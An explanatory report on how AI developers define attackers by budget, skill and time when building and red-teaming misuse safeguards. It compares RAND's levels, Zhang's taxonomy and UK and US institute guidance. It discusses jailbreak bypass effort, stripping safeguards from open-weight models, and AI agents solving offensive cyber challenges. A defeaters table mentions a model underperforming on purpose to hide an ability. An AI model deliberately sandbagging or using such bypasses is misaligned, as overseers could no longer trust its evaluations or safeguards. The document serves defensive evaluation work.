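# Defining the attacker by budget, skill and time in AI misuse safeguards

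## Why a misuse safeguard needs a defined attacker

A misuse safeguard is a technical measure that keeps the users of an AI model from getting harmful help from it. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model returns, and ban users who keep asking for dangerous things. They rely on these safeguards because they mostly leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Much of it is the same knowledge that vaccine researchers and network defenders need, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that removing all of it would severely reduce the models' usefulness.

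Attackers are people or groups trying to cause harm with a model's help. Many official documents call them "threat actors". RAND, an American research organisation, ranks them on a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the top operations of leading states. A filter that ends an amateur's attempt may delay an intelligence service by no more than an afternoon, so whether a safeguard works depends on whom it has to stop. Some safety arguments for AI models include a numerical definition of the attacker, such as someone with $1,000 or a novice with less than $30,000.

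Uplift is how much the model increases an attacker's chance of success or performance on a task. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds without the model and three in a hundred succeed with it, the uplift is two percentage points. The baseline without the model matters because attackers already have textbooks, search engines and other people's software, and a model that only repeats what these offer adds little.

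To test their safeguards, developers pay a red team, a group of people who look for bypasses (commonly called "jailbreaks"), which are ways to get the model to give help it should refuse. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose that the developer record how many harmful requests each member has got the model to answer after a given time spent trying. This measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, rather than only whether someone can.

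Such results can feed into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. One version for AI is the inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it could not give dangerous help even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, distinguish it from control arguments, which rest on the safeguards around a capable model. Clymer and colleagues point out that once tests show a model gives meaningful uplift, the developer can no longer use the inability argument and has to argue from the safeguards. Both arguments need a defined attacker. Advice that is useless to a specialist may be exactly what a beginner lacks, so a claim that a model could not give dangerous help is incomplete unless it specifies who would receive the help.

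### From a usage rule to a requirement

The rule "users must not get help with attacks" makes sense in a company's terms of service, but a red team cannot test it because it doesn't specify how much effort a safeguard must withstand. If ten specialists work for a year and one of them extracts a single useful answer, the safeguard has failed under a literal reading of the rule. Hardly any safeguard would pass by that standard. Clymer and colleagues, citing joint tests by American and British government institutes in 2024, described existing models as highly vulnerable to bypasses. If a trainee tries for an afternoon and gets nothing, the result is consistent with the rule but doesn't show that a more skilled user would also fail. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK government's AI Security Institute asks which measure of a safeguard developers should use, and what threshold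 on it fits a given level of risk.

Here is the same rule rewritten with an attacker in it. The example and all its figures are invented.

> The safeguards must prevent a lone person from using the model to shut down a mid-sized company's computer network. This person has no training in computer security, can spend at most $5,000, and has at most 16 weeks from first planning to finish. We assume that they reach the model only through our service and can use any bypass that others have published.

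This is a safeguard requirement, a written statement of what the safeguards must prevent, by whom and under which assumptions. The red team may spend up to $5,000 and work for up to 16 weeks, and its members must be at least as skilled as the attacker. The assumption about access excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, because anyone can run and alter them on a private machine where the developer has no account to ban. The requirement includes an assumption about other people's bypasses because a beginner who could never find one may still copy one. For the same reason, Clymer and colleagues let their red team use any bypass a real attacker could obtain.

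No finite test can show that an attacker has zero chance of success, so to define "prevent," the developer must also state the success rate or expected harm it will tolerate.

### The UK Institute's five steps

In February 2025 the UK institute published a process for evaluating safeguards that begins with such a statement. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

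1. State the safeguard requirements. The developer can derive them from its usage policy, its safety framework or its public commitments.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop harmful behaviour by the system once an attacker has access, some keep attackers from getting access at all, and some keep the others effective over time. Protection against theft of the model is a separate matter.
3. Gather and document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red teams, from fixed sets of test requests or from automated attacks. Outside parties should collect some of this evidence or assess it.
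4. Plan regular reassessment, because new bypasses turn up after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down the justification. The Institute sees value in outside review and in publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

The AI Security Institute illustrates the first step with the rule that "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks", which it turns into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so. This moves the duty from the user to the safeguard, but the requirement still covers every user. Specifying the attackers under consideration and any assumptions would narrow it, and the Institute calls this addition valuable but does not require it. Its summary of the steps includes no example attacker with a budget, skill level or operation length. Clymer and colleagues, three of whom work at the Institute,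 supplied one that May, a novice with a $30,000 budget, as a worked example of the first step.

### What NIST's draft asks about attackers

American guidance goes into more detail about attackers, though it also gives no numbers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the voluntary guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in 2025. It recommends that developers draw up "threat profiles" before they train a model. These are a form of threat model, a description of who attacks, by what route and against what target. Each profile lists the attackers, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how relevant the model is to each task and the resulting harm. One capability can call for several profiles, since a criminal organisation and a state might use it differently.

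The appendix on chemical and biological misuse comes closest to a definition. It separates states from other attackers and sketches three profiles for the latter:

- an organised violent group with several members and some funding;
- an individual with advanced scientific training;
- a lone actor or small group with limited expertise and resources.

Developers can rate each potential attacker on scientific expertise, available time, access to materials and money, and ability to use AI models, including getting past safeguards. The guideline lists skill, operation length and budget as headings but gives no figures for them, so two developers could both follow it and test against quite different attackers.

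The separate heading for using AI models is an improvement on a single line for "skill", because a person can be bad at laboratory work and very good at extracting answers from a chatbot. A developer who writes only "novice" doesn't specify which of these abilities the attacker lacks.

NIST does not appear to have finalised the guideline. It released this second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed NIST as processing the comments. A March 2026 update to Werner's (2024) *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* also describes the document as a draft, but gives that status as of August 2025.

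### Three jobs for one definition

A developer who settles on a single definition of the attacker knows whom the safeguard must stop, whom the red team must match and whose uplift to measure. But the same people usually can't stand in for the attacker in both red-team exercises and uplift tests.

A red team should be at least as capable as the attacker it represents. If its members have less skill, money or time than the attacker, their failure to get past the safeguard is weak evidence that the attacker would fail too. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants developers to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's and to make up any shortfall, for instance by giving the team deeper access to the model or an easier task. Clymer and colleagues want team members who are, on average, more competent than the individual novice, and they would hire contractors for their record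 at getting past safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers already give testers at least the means they expect attackers to have. Using a stronger team than necessary is the cautious choice, because it makes the safeguard look weaker than the attacker would find it.

An uplift study is unreliable if its participants are more skilled than the attacker they stand in for. To measure how much a model helps novices, a developer has to compare novices who use the model with novices who don't. Specialists may succeed at the task unaided, in which case the measured uplift is close to zero even if a novice's would be large. They may also make good use of hints that a novice would miss, which makes the measured uplift too large. The developer can't know in advance whether specialists will make the result too low or too high. A developer that defines its attacker as a novice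 therefore needs skilled people to attack the safeguard and real novices to measure the uplift.

### Time for the operation and time for the bypass

A developer that sets a limit on an attacker's money or time also has to state what the limit covers. Clymer and colleagues distinguish the time an attacker spends on the whole attempt from the time spent getting past the safeguards. A developer that confuses the two will aim for the wrong strength of safeguard.

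Suppose the invented attacker with 16 weeks would need 30 weeks to carry out the attack without the model and 12 weeks with an unguarded one. The unguarded model makes the attack possible, with four weeks to spare. A safeguard that can be bypassed may still prevent it. A five-week bypass would bring the total to 17 weeks, which is over the limit, while a three-week bypass would bring it to 15 and the attack would succeed. The red team's target is therefore a little over four weeks of delay. A developer who reads the 16 weeks as time for the bypass alone will demand about four times as much delay as necessary.

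The required delay grows with the operation length. An attacker with 25 weeks can use 13 of them for a bypass. An attacker with 30 weeks or more can succeed without the model, which then only makes the attack faster. The budget is divided in the same way, because money spent on the bypass is unavailable for the rest of the operation.

This arithmetic assumes that an attacker who puts in the weeks is certain to succeed. A serious estimate would use probabilities but make the same comparison. Clymer and colleagues note that experts may not need an elaborate calculation if a bypass generally takes users more time than the model's answers save them. This reasoning suits slow operations, but they concede that this kind of safety case is difficult to justify when an attacker can do significant harm with a small number of requests.

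### Limits set too low or too high

If the defined attacker's limits are too low, dangerous attackers fall outside them. A safeguard may stop everyone with $5,000 and 16 weeks, and every line of the safety case may be correct, while a group with $50,000 and a year gets the help it wants. The developer will have trouble noticing, because it has fitted the red team to the same limits. The same thing can happen when the defined attacker is strong enough but the test uses fewer resources than a real attempt would. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to allow for any gap between their own effort and an attacker's. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* reports a similar warning from the UK institute that people should read an estimate of a model's cyber risk with the test's computing budget in mind.

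If the limits are too high, nobody knows how to build a safeguard that meets the requirement. Clymer and colleagues observe that human experts are highly skilled at finding new attacks. A safeguard that must withstand such experts for an unlimited time will probably fail. The developer can then withhold the model or tighten its filters until they also block honest users, a problem the Frontier Model Forum associates with filters tuned to catch as much as possible. Clymer and colleagues also fear that overcautious evaluations will amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no good reason.

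The strongest attackers may gain little from the model, which is a better reason to leave them out than the difficulty of stopping them. As the U.S. AI Safety Institute remarks, attackers may already have tools that serve them better. But this is an empirical claim about uplift that can be false for a particular model, so a developer who relies on it should provide evidence for it.

Some uncertainty will remain however the developer defines the attacker. A developer often cannot reproduce an attacker's resources, time or niche expertise, and a realistic test may be unethical or too dangerous. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore suggests a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk a developer measures before release and the risk it expects in the real world. The buffer should be larger where the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. A wider margin covers more of the attackers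 who fall outside the definition, but it also makes the safeguard harder to build and probably more restrictive for other users.

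## Two scales that rank attackers by resources and skill

In its draft, NIST tells developers to consider an attacker's skill, time and money but gives no figures for them. Two published scales give figures. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five levels and gives each level a headcount, a duration and a budget. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) scores an attacker on six attributes and keeps the scores separate.

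### RAND's five levels

RAND calls its levels operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each level describes a reference operation, and an attack falls within the level if it is roughly comparable to that operation or weaker.

| Level | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
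| OC2, opportunistic professionals | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; only insiders have access to the target |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 | Experience in several fields, including espionage and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
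| OC5, top-priority operations by leading states | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art in those fields | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades |

The titles are only examples, and RAND wants readers to rely on the descriptions. The OC1 reference attacker, for example, is called an "amateur" but has some professional training. The levels also rank operations rather than people, so an experienced hacker who sends out untargeted attacks counts as OC1. The leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year and reserve OC5 for a handful.

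The budget covers only the operation itself. States reuse tools they have already paid for, so RAND warns that the cost of developing an attack from scratch overstates what one more attack costs them. Two attackers who each spend $1,000 can therefore start with very different resources, so the last column shows what each attacker already has.

The budget limits rise unevenly from level to level, by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100. An attacker with $30,000, like the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example, exceeds the OC2 limit but has only 3 percent of the OC3 limit.

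### Where the figures came from and what they were for

RAND developed the levels in consultation with experts. For the report as a whole, it interviewed 32 people, including government security officials, industry security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and its account of the method includes no calculation or cost data to support the budget figures. The $1,000 ceiling is thus a convention that experts found reasonable, rather than a measured boundary between amateurs and professionals.

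RAND (2024) designed the scale only for the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters). A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The report does not cover misuse by people who access the model through its ordinary service, which is the problem misuse safeguards address.

RAND used the levels to work out which defences a company needs against each kind of attacker. It listed 38 types of attack that could bring a thief closer to the weights and asked experts how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed with each type against an average technology company with standard defences. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 percent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 percent, in steps of 20 percentage points. RAND treated anything above 1 as feasible. It also set five security levels, each matched to an attacker level, and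 generally put the defence against an attack into the lowest one whose matching attacker could carry it out. Bribing staff, for instance, scores 1 at OC1 and OC2 but 4 at OC3, so defences against bribery belong in the third security level.

By that rule, 10 of the 38 types of attack are feasible at OC1, 15 at OC2 and all 38 at OC5. The scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND settled on what it calls a "center of mass" of their opinions. The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two highest levels, so the scores at the lower end of the scale may be more reliable.

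A low score also applies to a single attempt, and there are many more amateurs than intelligence services. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65 percent.

None of these scores applies to misuse. The chance that an OC1 attacker can trick an employee into giving up a password doesn't show how much a chatbot would help the same person plan an attack on somebody else. A developer can use OC1 to describe the attacker for a misuse safeguard, but still has to find out what that attacker can do with the model.

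### The same numbers two years later

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the levels to a different target for theft, the techniques and design know-how behind AI models. They reprint the 2024 definitions with the same numbers. With help from 20 experts consulted at and around a May 2025 workshop, they list 44 types of attack, six of them specific to know-how. They define five new security levels to match OC1 to OC5. The experts judged several of the attacks feasible even for OC1, mainly because those attacks exploit the defender's own mistakes.

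Fixed definitions make the two reports easy to compare. But $1,000 may not have bought the same attack in July 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report, as it did in 2024. RAND had warned in the first report that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. A developer who uses the scale therefore has to reassess periodically what an OC1 attacker can do, even if the definition of OC1 doesn't change.

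The 2026 report also separates two abilities that matter for misuse, the ability to obtain something and the ability to use it. The OC levels rank only the ability to obtain it. A thief who obtains a training technique gains little without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could still sell it.

### Six attributes instead of one level

Zhang wrote the taxonomy as a master's project at Tsinghua University, for developers deciding whether to release an open-weight model. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table summarizes its 29 tiers.

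| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert | Pioneer |
| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed | Aware | Educated | Skilled | Authoritative |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed | Group | Specialised | Structured | Institutional |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, lasting facilities | (none) |
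| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Zhang adapts the technical sophistication scale from STIX 2.1, a standard format that companies and governments use to share information about cyber threats. STIX grades attackers on seven levels, from no skill to strategic capabilities. Zhang keeps the progression from using existing tools to discovering new things, but applies it to AI models and reduces it to five tiers. A Basic attacker types prompts into an existing service, an Intermediate attacker runs a model independently, and an Advanced attacker builds automated workflows around a model. An Expert can change the model's weights, for example by training it further. A Pioneer achieves things that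 the field had thought out of reach.

Prior domain knowledge is what the attacker knows about the weapon or the target without help from AI. RAND's skill column roughly matches this attribute for cyberattacks, and RAND has no column for skill with AI. NIST's draft also treats domain knowledge and skill with AI separately.

The five grades of organisation depend on structure as well as headcount. Zhang takes most of them from a model of terrorist groups that its author, Kilberg, applied to 254 historical cases. Each grade adds one property:

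- Siloed: one person, or up to four, who do everything themselves.
- Group: roughly four to twelve people with an informal leader.
- Specialised: twelve to thirty people with defined roles.
- Structured: thirty to a hundred people under a central command, who can recover from failures and keep up a campaign.
- Institutional: a hundred or more people, with records and training that preserve knowledge when members leave.

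Infrastructure is what the attacker can already use, while financial capacity is what they could still buy. A student with a key to a university laboratory may have little money but can use equipment that a richer outsider can't.

The money and time tiers rest on more data than RAND's figures do, although the data are not a perfect fit. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 each. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. These sums are what the attackers spent, and they may have had more. Budget is also a poor guide to harm, since the 2001 attacks would fit under RAND's ceiling for OC3.

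For time, Zhang combines planning periods from 272 American terrorism cases with figures on how long intruders went unnoticed in computer networks, a median of 14 days in 2025. The terrorism figures cover preparation and the network figures cover what happens after the break-in, so neither measures the length of an operation from start to finish. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both as rough proxies.

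### One attacker on both scales

One hypothetical attacker is a network administrator who knows computer security well. She works alone, has $800 and can spend two months on one attack. She owns an ordinary computer and has used AI only through chat apps.

| What is known about her | RAND | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | OC1 or OC2 | Siloed, tier 1 |
| Knows computer security well | OC2 | Skilled, tier 4 |
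| Has $800 | OC1 | Under $1,000, tier 1 |
| Has two months | OC2 or slightly above | One to six months, tier 4 |
| Owns an ordinary computer | OC1 | Public resources, tier 1 |
| Uses chat apps only | Not covered | Basic, tier 1 |

Suppose an attacker has an OC1 budget but more than eight weeks to work. If a developer classifies her as OC1 based on her budget, the red team gets several days to find a bypass. A bypass that takes two weeks would take longer than an entire OC1 operation, so the safeguard would pass. But this attacker could find the bypass and still have more than six weeks for the attack itself.

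OC2 fits her better, but its budget is more than twelve times hers. The difference matters when spending more improves results. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models completed more cyber tasks when testers paid for more computation. A red team with $10,000 may succeed by spending more than she could, so its tests may overstate what she can do, which is an error on the cautious side.

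The OC scale has the same problem with attackers who have money but no skill. On budget alone, the novice with $30,000 belongs in OC3, next to ten experienced professionals. OC3 already groups disgruntled employees with crime syndicates, although the employee has far less money and expertise and is dangerous because they can walk into the building. RAND put the two together because defending against either takes a similar investment. That grouping makes sense for planning a company's defences, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how much a model's advice adds to what each attacker can already do.

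Separate scores show where a model could help an attacker. Zhang compares a radicalised graduate researcher, who has the knowledge but little money, with a criminal group of five that has more money and is better at using AI but knows less about its targets. Both could be called "moderately capable", but they need different tests. For the researcher, Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps real specialists with planning, and for the group, whether it supplies the missing knowledge over several sessions.

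Zhang's scores also have a weakness, because attackers can use one attribute to make up for another. Someone with $500,000 can hire the skill they lack, and someone with six months can learn part of it. A low knowledge score may therefore no longer be accurate by the end of the attacker's effort.

### The case for simple levels

RAND knew that it was compressing several things into one scale, but argues that companies and governments need a common reference. It says that organisations that each define their own threats can arrive at "wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes. That may be tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but less so when the public shares the risk. RAND also tells readers to choose the level that fits best and adjust it where their own attacker differs.

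A level is easy to put into a requirement. If a safeguard must stop an OC1 attacker, a red team can start with one person, a few days and $1,000. One published safety case for cyberattacks takes its $1,000 attacker from RAND. But Zhang's tiers allow 12,500 different profiles. No developer can test more than a few of them, so somebody has to choose, and a developer who wants a favourable result could choose an attacker the safeguard happens to stop. Zhang proposes that developers publish the profile before the test and that an outside body check that they kept to it.

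More categories also mean more chances to score someone wrongly. Zhang describes the graduate researcher as having little experience with AI beyond consumer chat services, which is the Basic tier, but scores the person as Intermediate, the tier for people who run their own models. Zhang also describes the criminal group as having "intermediate technical fluency" but scores it as Advanced. If Zhang's two examples don't quite match the definitions, two companies are unlikely to give the same attacker the same score without a lot of practice.

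A developer could combine the two approaches by starting from OC2 and listing the exceptions. For the administrator, these would be a budget of $800, a length of two months and no infrastructure. The list adds one line and gives the red team the details it needs. It should also cover skill with AI, which RAND had no reason to consider because it was looking at theft.

### Time limits when the model is public

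RAND's levels lose their original use once a developer publishes a model's weights, because attackers can download the weights instead of stealing them. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a public model. Attackers still have limited money and time, but a time limit in a safeguard requirement no longer serves the same purpose.

The hypothetical attacker in the previous section had 16 weeks and needed 12 with an unguarded model, so a safeguard that took five weeks to bypass would stop the attack. This works if every attacker has to spend those five weeks, or if the developer can close a published bypass before many people copy it. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can spend five weeks removing the safeguards and post the altered copy. The next attacker only has to download it, and finishes with almost four weeks to spare. The developer can't repair that copy, see who uses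 it or take it back.

Skill becomes less of a limit in the same way, because the administrator can run a ready-made copy without knowing how to alter a model's weights. A developer of an open-weight model should therefore assume that even a Basic attacker may get a version that an Expert has altered. Zhang proposes matching a test's effort to the attacker's technical tier, such as simple prompting for Basic attackers and further training of the model for Experts. Applying this to one attacker at a time would understate the risk from an open-weight model, because attackers share their work.

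A third difficulty is that attackers can start using the model at any time after its release. An operation length of two months specifies how long the attacker works, but not when the work begins. Someone who starts three years after the release has the same two months but may have better tools to combine with the old model, and the same $800 may buy more computation. Zhang's time attribute includes preparation for an attack but not its date. This is less of a problem for a hosted model, because its developer can reassess it every few months and withdraw it if the result has changed.

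A time limit can still be useful in an uplift study, where it sets how long the participants work with the unguarded model. If the model gives them no uplift in that time, the developer has evidence for an inability argument. That evidence becomes weaker as tools improve, so the margin of safety has to allow for later progress.

Developers can also compare the model with what is already public. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological know-how, and other open-weight models did about as well. Such a comparison can show that one more release adds little risk, but it can't show that the total risk is low. Each release also raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

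In April 2026 Zhang reviewed how the safety policies of twelve AI companies describe attackers. Most of the detailed descriptions came from companies that keep their weights closed. Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which have the most need to define attackers well, had mostly published none.

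## A cyberattack safety case built on a $1,000 attacker

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, which Goemans and colleagues published in November 2024, uses RAND's $1,000 figure. Four of its seven authors worked at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and three at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The template shows how a developer could make an inability argument about cyberattacks, using a hypothetical model as the example.

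The attacker in the worked example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or engineer who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity. This person has up to $1,000, several weeks and access to commercial AI models. The developer has to show that the model can't help the attacker find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water or health systems.

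An inability argument doesn't rely on safeguards, so the definition of the attacker determines only whose performance the developer measures and how much improvement is too much.

### Seven attackers and three budgets

Goemans and colleagues rank attackers on a ladder of seven steps.

| Step | Who it covers | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | Someone with no technical, coding or security skills, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks |
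| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical skills but little or no security knowledge | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | Professionals with 1 to 3 years' experience, less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | Professionals with 3 to 10 years' experience and a technical speciality | Up to $1,000 | Not stated |
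| Cybersecurity expert | Not defined | Not stated | Not stated |
| Moderately resourced nation state | Also covers companies that sell intrusion services | $1 million to $10 million | Several months |
| Well-resourced nation state | State attackers with expertise in every part of the field | $10 million to $1 billion | Years |

The first four steps on the ladder have the same budget, so a worker who can't code differs from a professional with ten years' experience in little except skill. The ladder doesn't include a novice with $30,000, who could pay for far more computation.

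Organised crime has no clear place either. RAND's OC3 includes crime syndicates with up to $1 million, but in the template a gang with $300,000 has too much money for the practitioner step and too little for the state step. The cybersecurity expert step might have filled the gap if the template had defined it. The omission matters because criminals have a strong motive to use AI. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that financially motivated attackers are likely to adopt AI if it makes their existing operations much cheaper.

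The template also departs from RAND's time limits. Goemans and colleagues call the non-technical novice equivalent to OC1 but give the novice several weeks. In RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, an OC1 operation lasts several days, and several weeks belongs to OC2, which has a $10,000 budget. The novice therefore has an OC1 budget but an OC2 time limit. RAND gives an OC4 operation a year, while the attacker the template treats as equivalent has several months. A tester who looked up OC1 in RAND's report would give participants a few days and could miss any help that takes two weeks to produce results.

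### Uplift as reaching a higher step

Under the template's definition, which is narrower than usual, a model uplifts attackers only if it lets them perform like attackers on a higher step. Suppose a test has 40 tasks, of which non-experts solve 6 without the model and apprentices solve 18. A non-expert who solves 20 with the model's help has reached a higher step, but one who solves 17 has received no uplift by this definition, despite almost tripling their score.

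Counting uplift only when a model raises an attacker to the next level gives developers a clear standard to meet. Nearly any useful tool helps a little, so a developer who had to show no improvement at all would almost always fail. But the result depends on how far apart the levels are, and by this measure a model can never uplift a well-resourced nation state, because that is the highest level.

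The definition also ignores the number of attacks. A practitioner who can use a model to launch fifty attacks in the time one used to take stays on the same step if none of them is better than before. Goemans and colleagues concede this and call for a framework that covers larger and more frequent attacks.

The risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) have four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why the first two matter. If 500 attackers each launch 4 attacks a year, 1 percent of attacks succeed and each success costs $100,000, the expected damage is $2 million a year. If an AI model lets each attacker launch 20 attacks a year instead, the expected damage rises to $10 million, even though there is no uplift in the template's sense.

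Attackers may not increase their output just because a model makes one task easier. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, although language models can write phishing emails. Phishing operations may not have been limited by writing, or criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. To estimate attack volume, a developer has to know what currently limits the attackers, which it can't learn from test scores alone.

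### From the claim to the test result

The template is a tree of claims. At the top is the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and the developer keeps replacing broad claims with narrower ones until evidence can support them directly. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to one. For the technical non-expert, the argument runs as follows:

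1. Separate conventional cyberattacks from novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an unknown kind of attack, so the developer promises to watch for new ones after release, revise the safety case if they appear and take the model offline in an emergency.
2. List the threat models for conventional attacks, which the template calls risk models.
3. Choose proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant has to find a hidden string of characters in a practice system. A computer can grade them automatically.
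4. Set the pass mark by finding out how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search.
5. Run the tests in the ways an attacker might use the model. A person can consult it as a chatbot, or it can work as an agent that carries out the steps itself, with or without human guidance.
6. Show that the testers brought out the model's full ability, or at least as much of it as this attacker could.

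If no result reaches the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that the model can't uplift the non-expert. This conclusion, together with similar results for the other risk models, supports the safety case's top-level claim.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot use the emergency plan in the first step. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight about future risks.

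The pass mark requires experiments with real people, which are expensive, and volunteers may lack a real attacker's determination. A developer can ask experts to estimate the scores instead, but Goemans and colleagues warn that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data on human uplift.

### How the claims can fail

Goemans and colleagues attach "defeaters" to the claims. A defeater is a reason a claim could be false despite the evidence for it. Reviewers can use the defeaters to see where the safety case might be wrong.

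| Claim | Defeater | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer will catch and stop novel attacks | Harm may come too quickly, and the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product | Left to a full safety case |
| The list of risk models is adequate | Governments keep some methods of attack secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| The tasks and pass marks are adequate | The developer may choose tasks that the model does badly on, and combined scores may not reflect real ability | Ask outsiders to validate the choice |
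| The testers tried hard enough | Attackers may keep better techniques to themselves or have better training data | Set cautious pass marks |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | Further training may fail to bring out an ability that the model is hiding | Watch for sudden jumps between related models |

The template treats every claim as either true or false, although the paper suggests that later versions could assign probabilities. Probabilities would make a large difference. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and the developer is 90 percent sure of each, the chance that all five are true is only 59 percent.

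Two RAND studies show how much the conclusion can depend on how testers use the model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with AI tools. The uplift in completing three full attack chains was mostly statistically insignificant, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI.

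That result would have been weak evidence for a developer's inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards. The trial measured the models with their safeguards in place. Half the participants with AI access had a model refuse at least one request, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer, with two Anthropic models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. Participants in the earlier trial, who used chatbots, had spent up to eight hours on the challenges.

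The second study had no novice group, and it changed both the models and how they were used, so it can't show which change mattered more. That uncertainty hardly matters for the template's attacker, an engineer who can install software. The agents cost less than 2 percent of that attacker's budget. A developer who had tested only people with chatbots would have reached the wrong conclusion within months.

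### Checking the easiest scenario first

No developer can test every combination of attacker, harm and target. Goemans and colleagues therefore tell developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities to cause harm. If an AI model can't enable these, they reason, it is unlikely to be a serious concern under the other risk models.

The worked example is not the easiest scenario on the template's own scale. The non-technical novice ranks one level below the technical non-expert, and an ordinary company is usually easier to attack than a power grid. A developer could reply that the rule covers only unacceptable harm, and that a novice's attack on a small firm doesn't cause it. But then choosing the easiest scenario depends on where acceptable harm ends, which the template leaves others to decide.

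AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* states the rule in terms of actions: a model that can't perform the easiest risky actions is very likely to fail at harder ones. This is sensible when the model does the whole job, but less convincing when it assists a person, because the same help can be useless to a beginner and valuable to a specialist.

Suppose an attack has ten stages and the model can help with only the eighth. A novice gets stuck at the second and gains nothing, while an expert who can do the other nine alone may now succeed. Or suppose a third of the model's answers are wrong. An expert spots most of the errors and saves time, but a novice wastes time on them. In both cases, a developer who tests only the weakest attacker finds no uplift and misses how much the model helps experts.

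In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) expects AI to expand what cyber operations can achieve mainly by easing the shortage of expert staff. A large organisation that has targets and infrastructure but too few specialists could use this help immediately, in a way that a lone novice can't.

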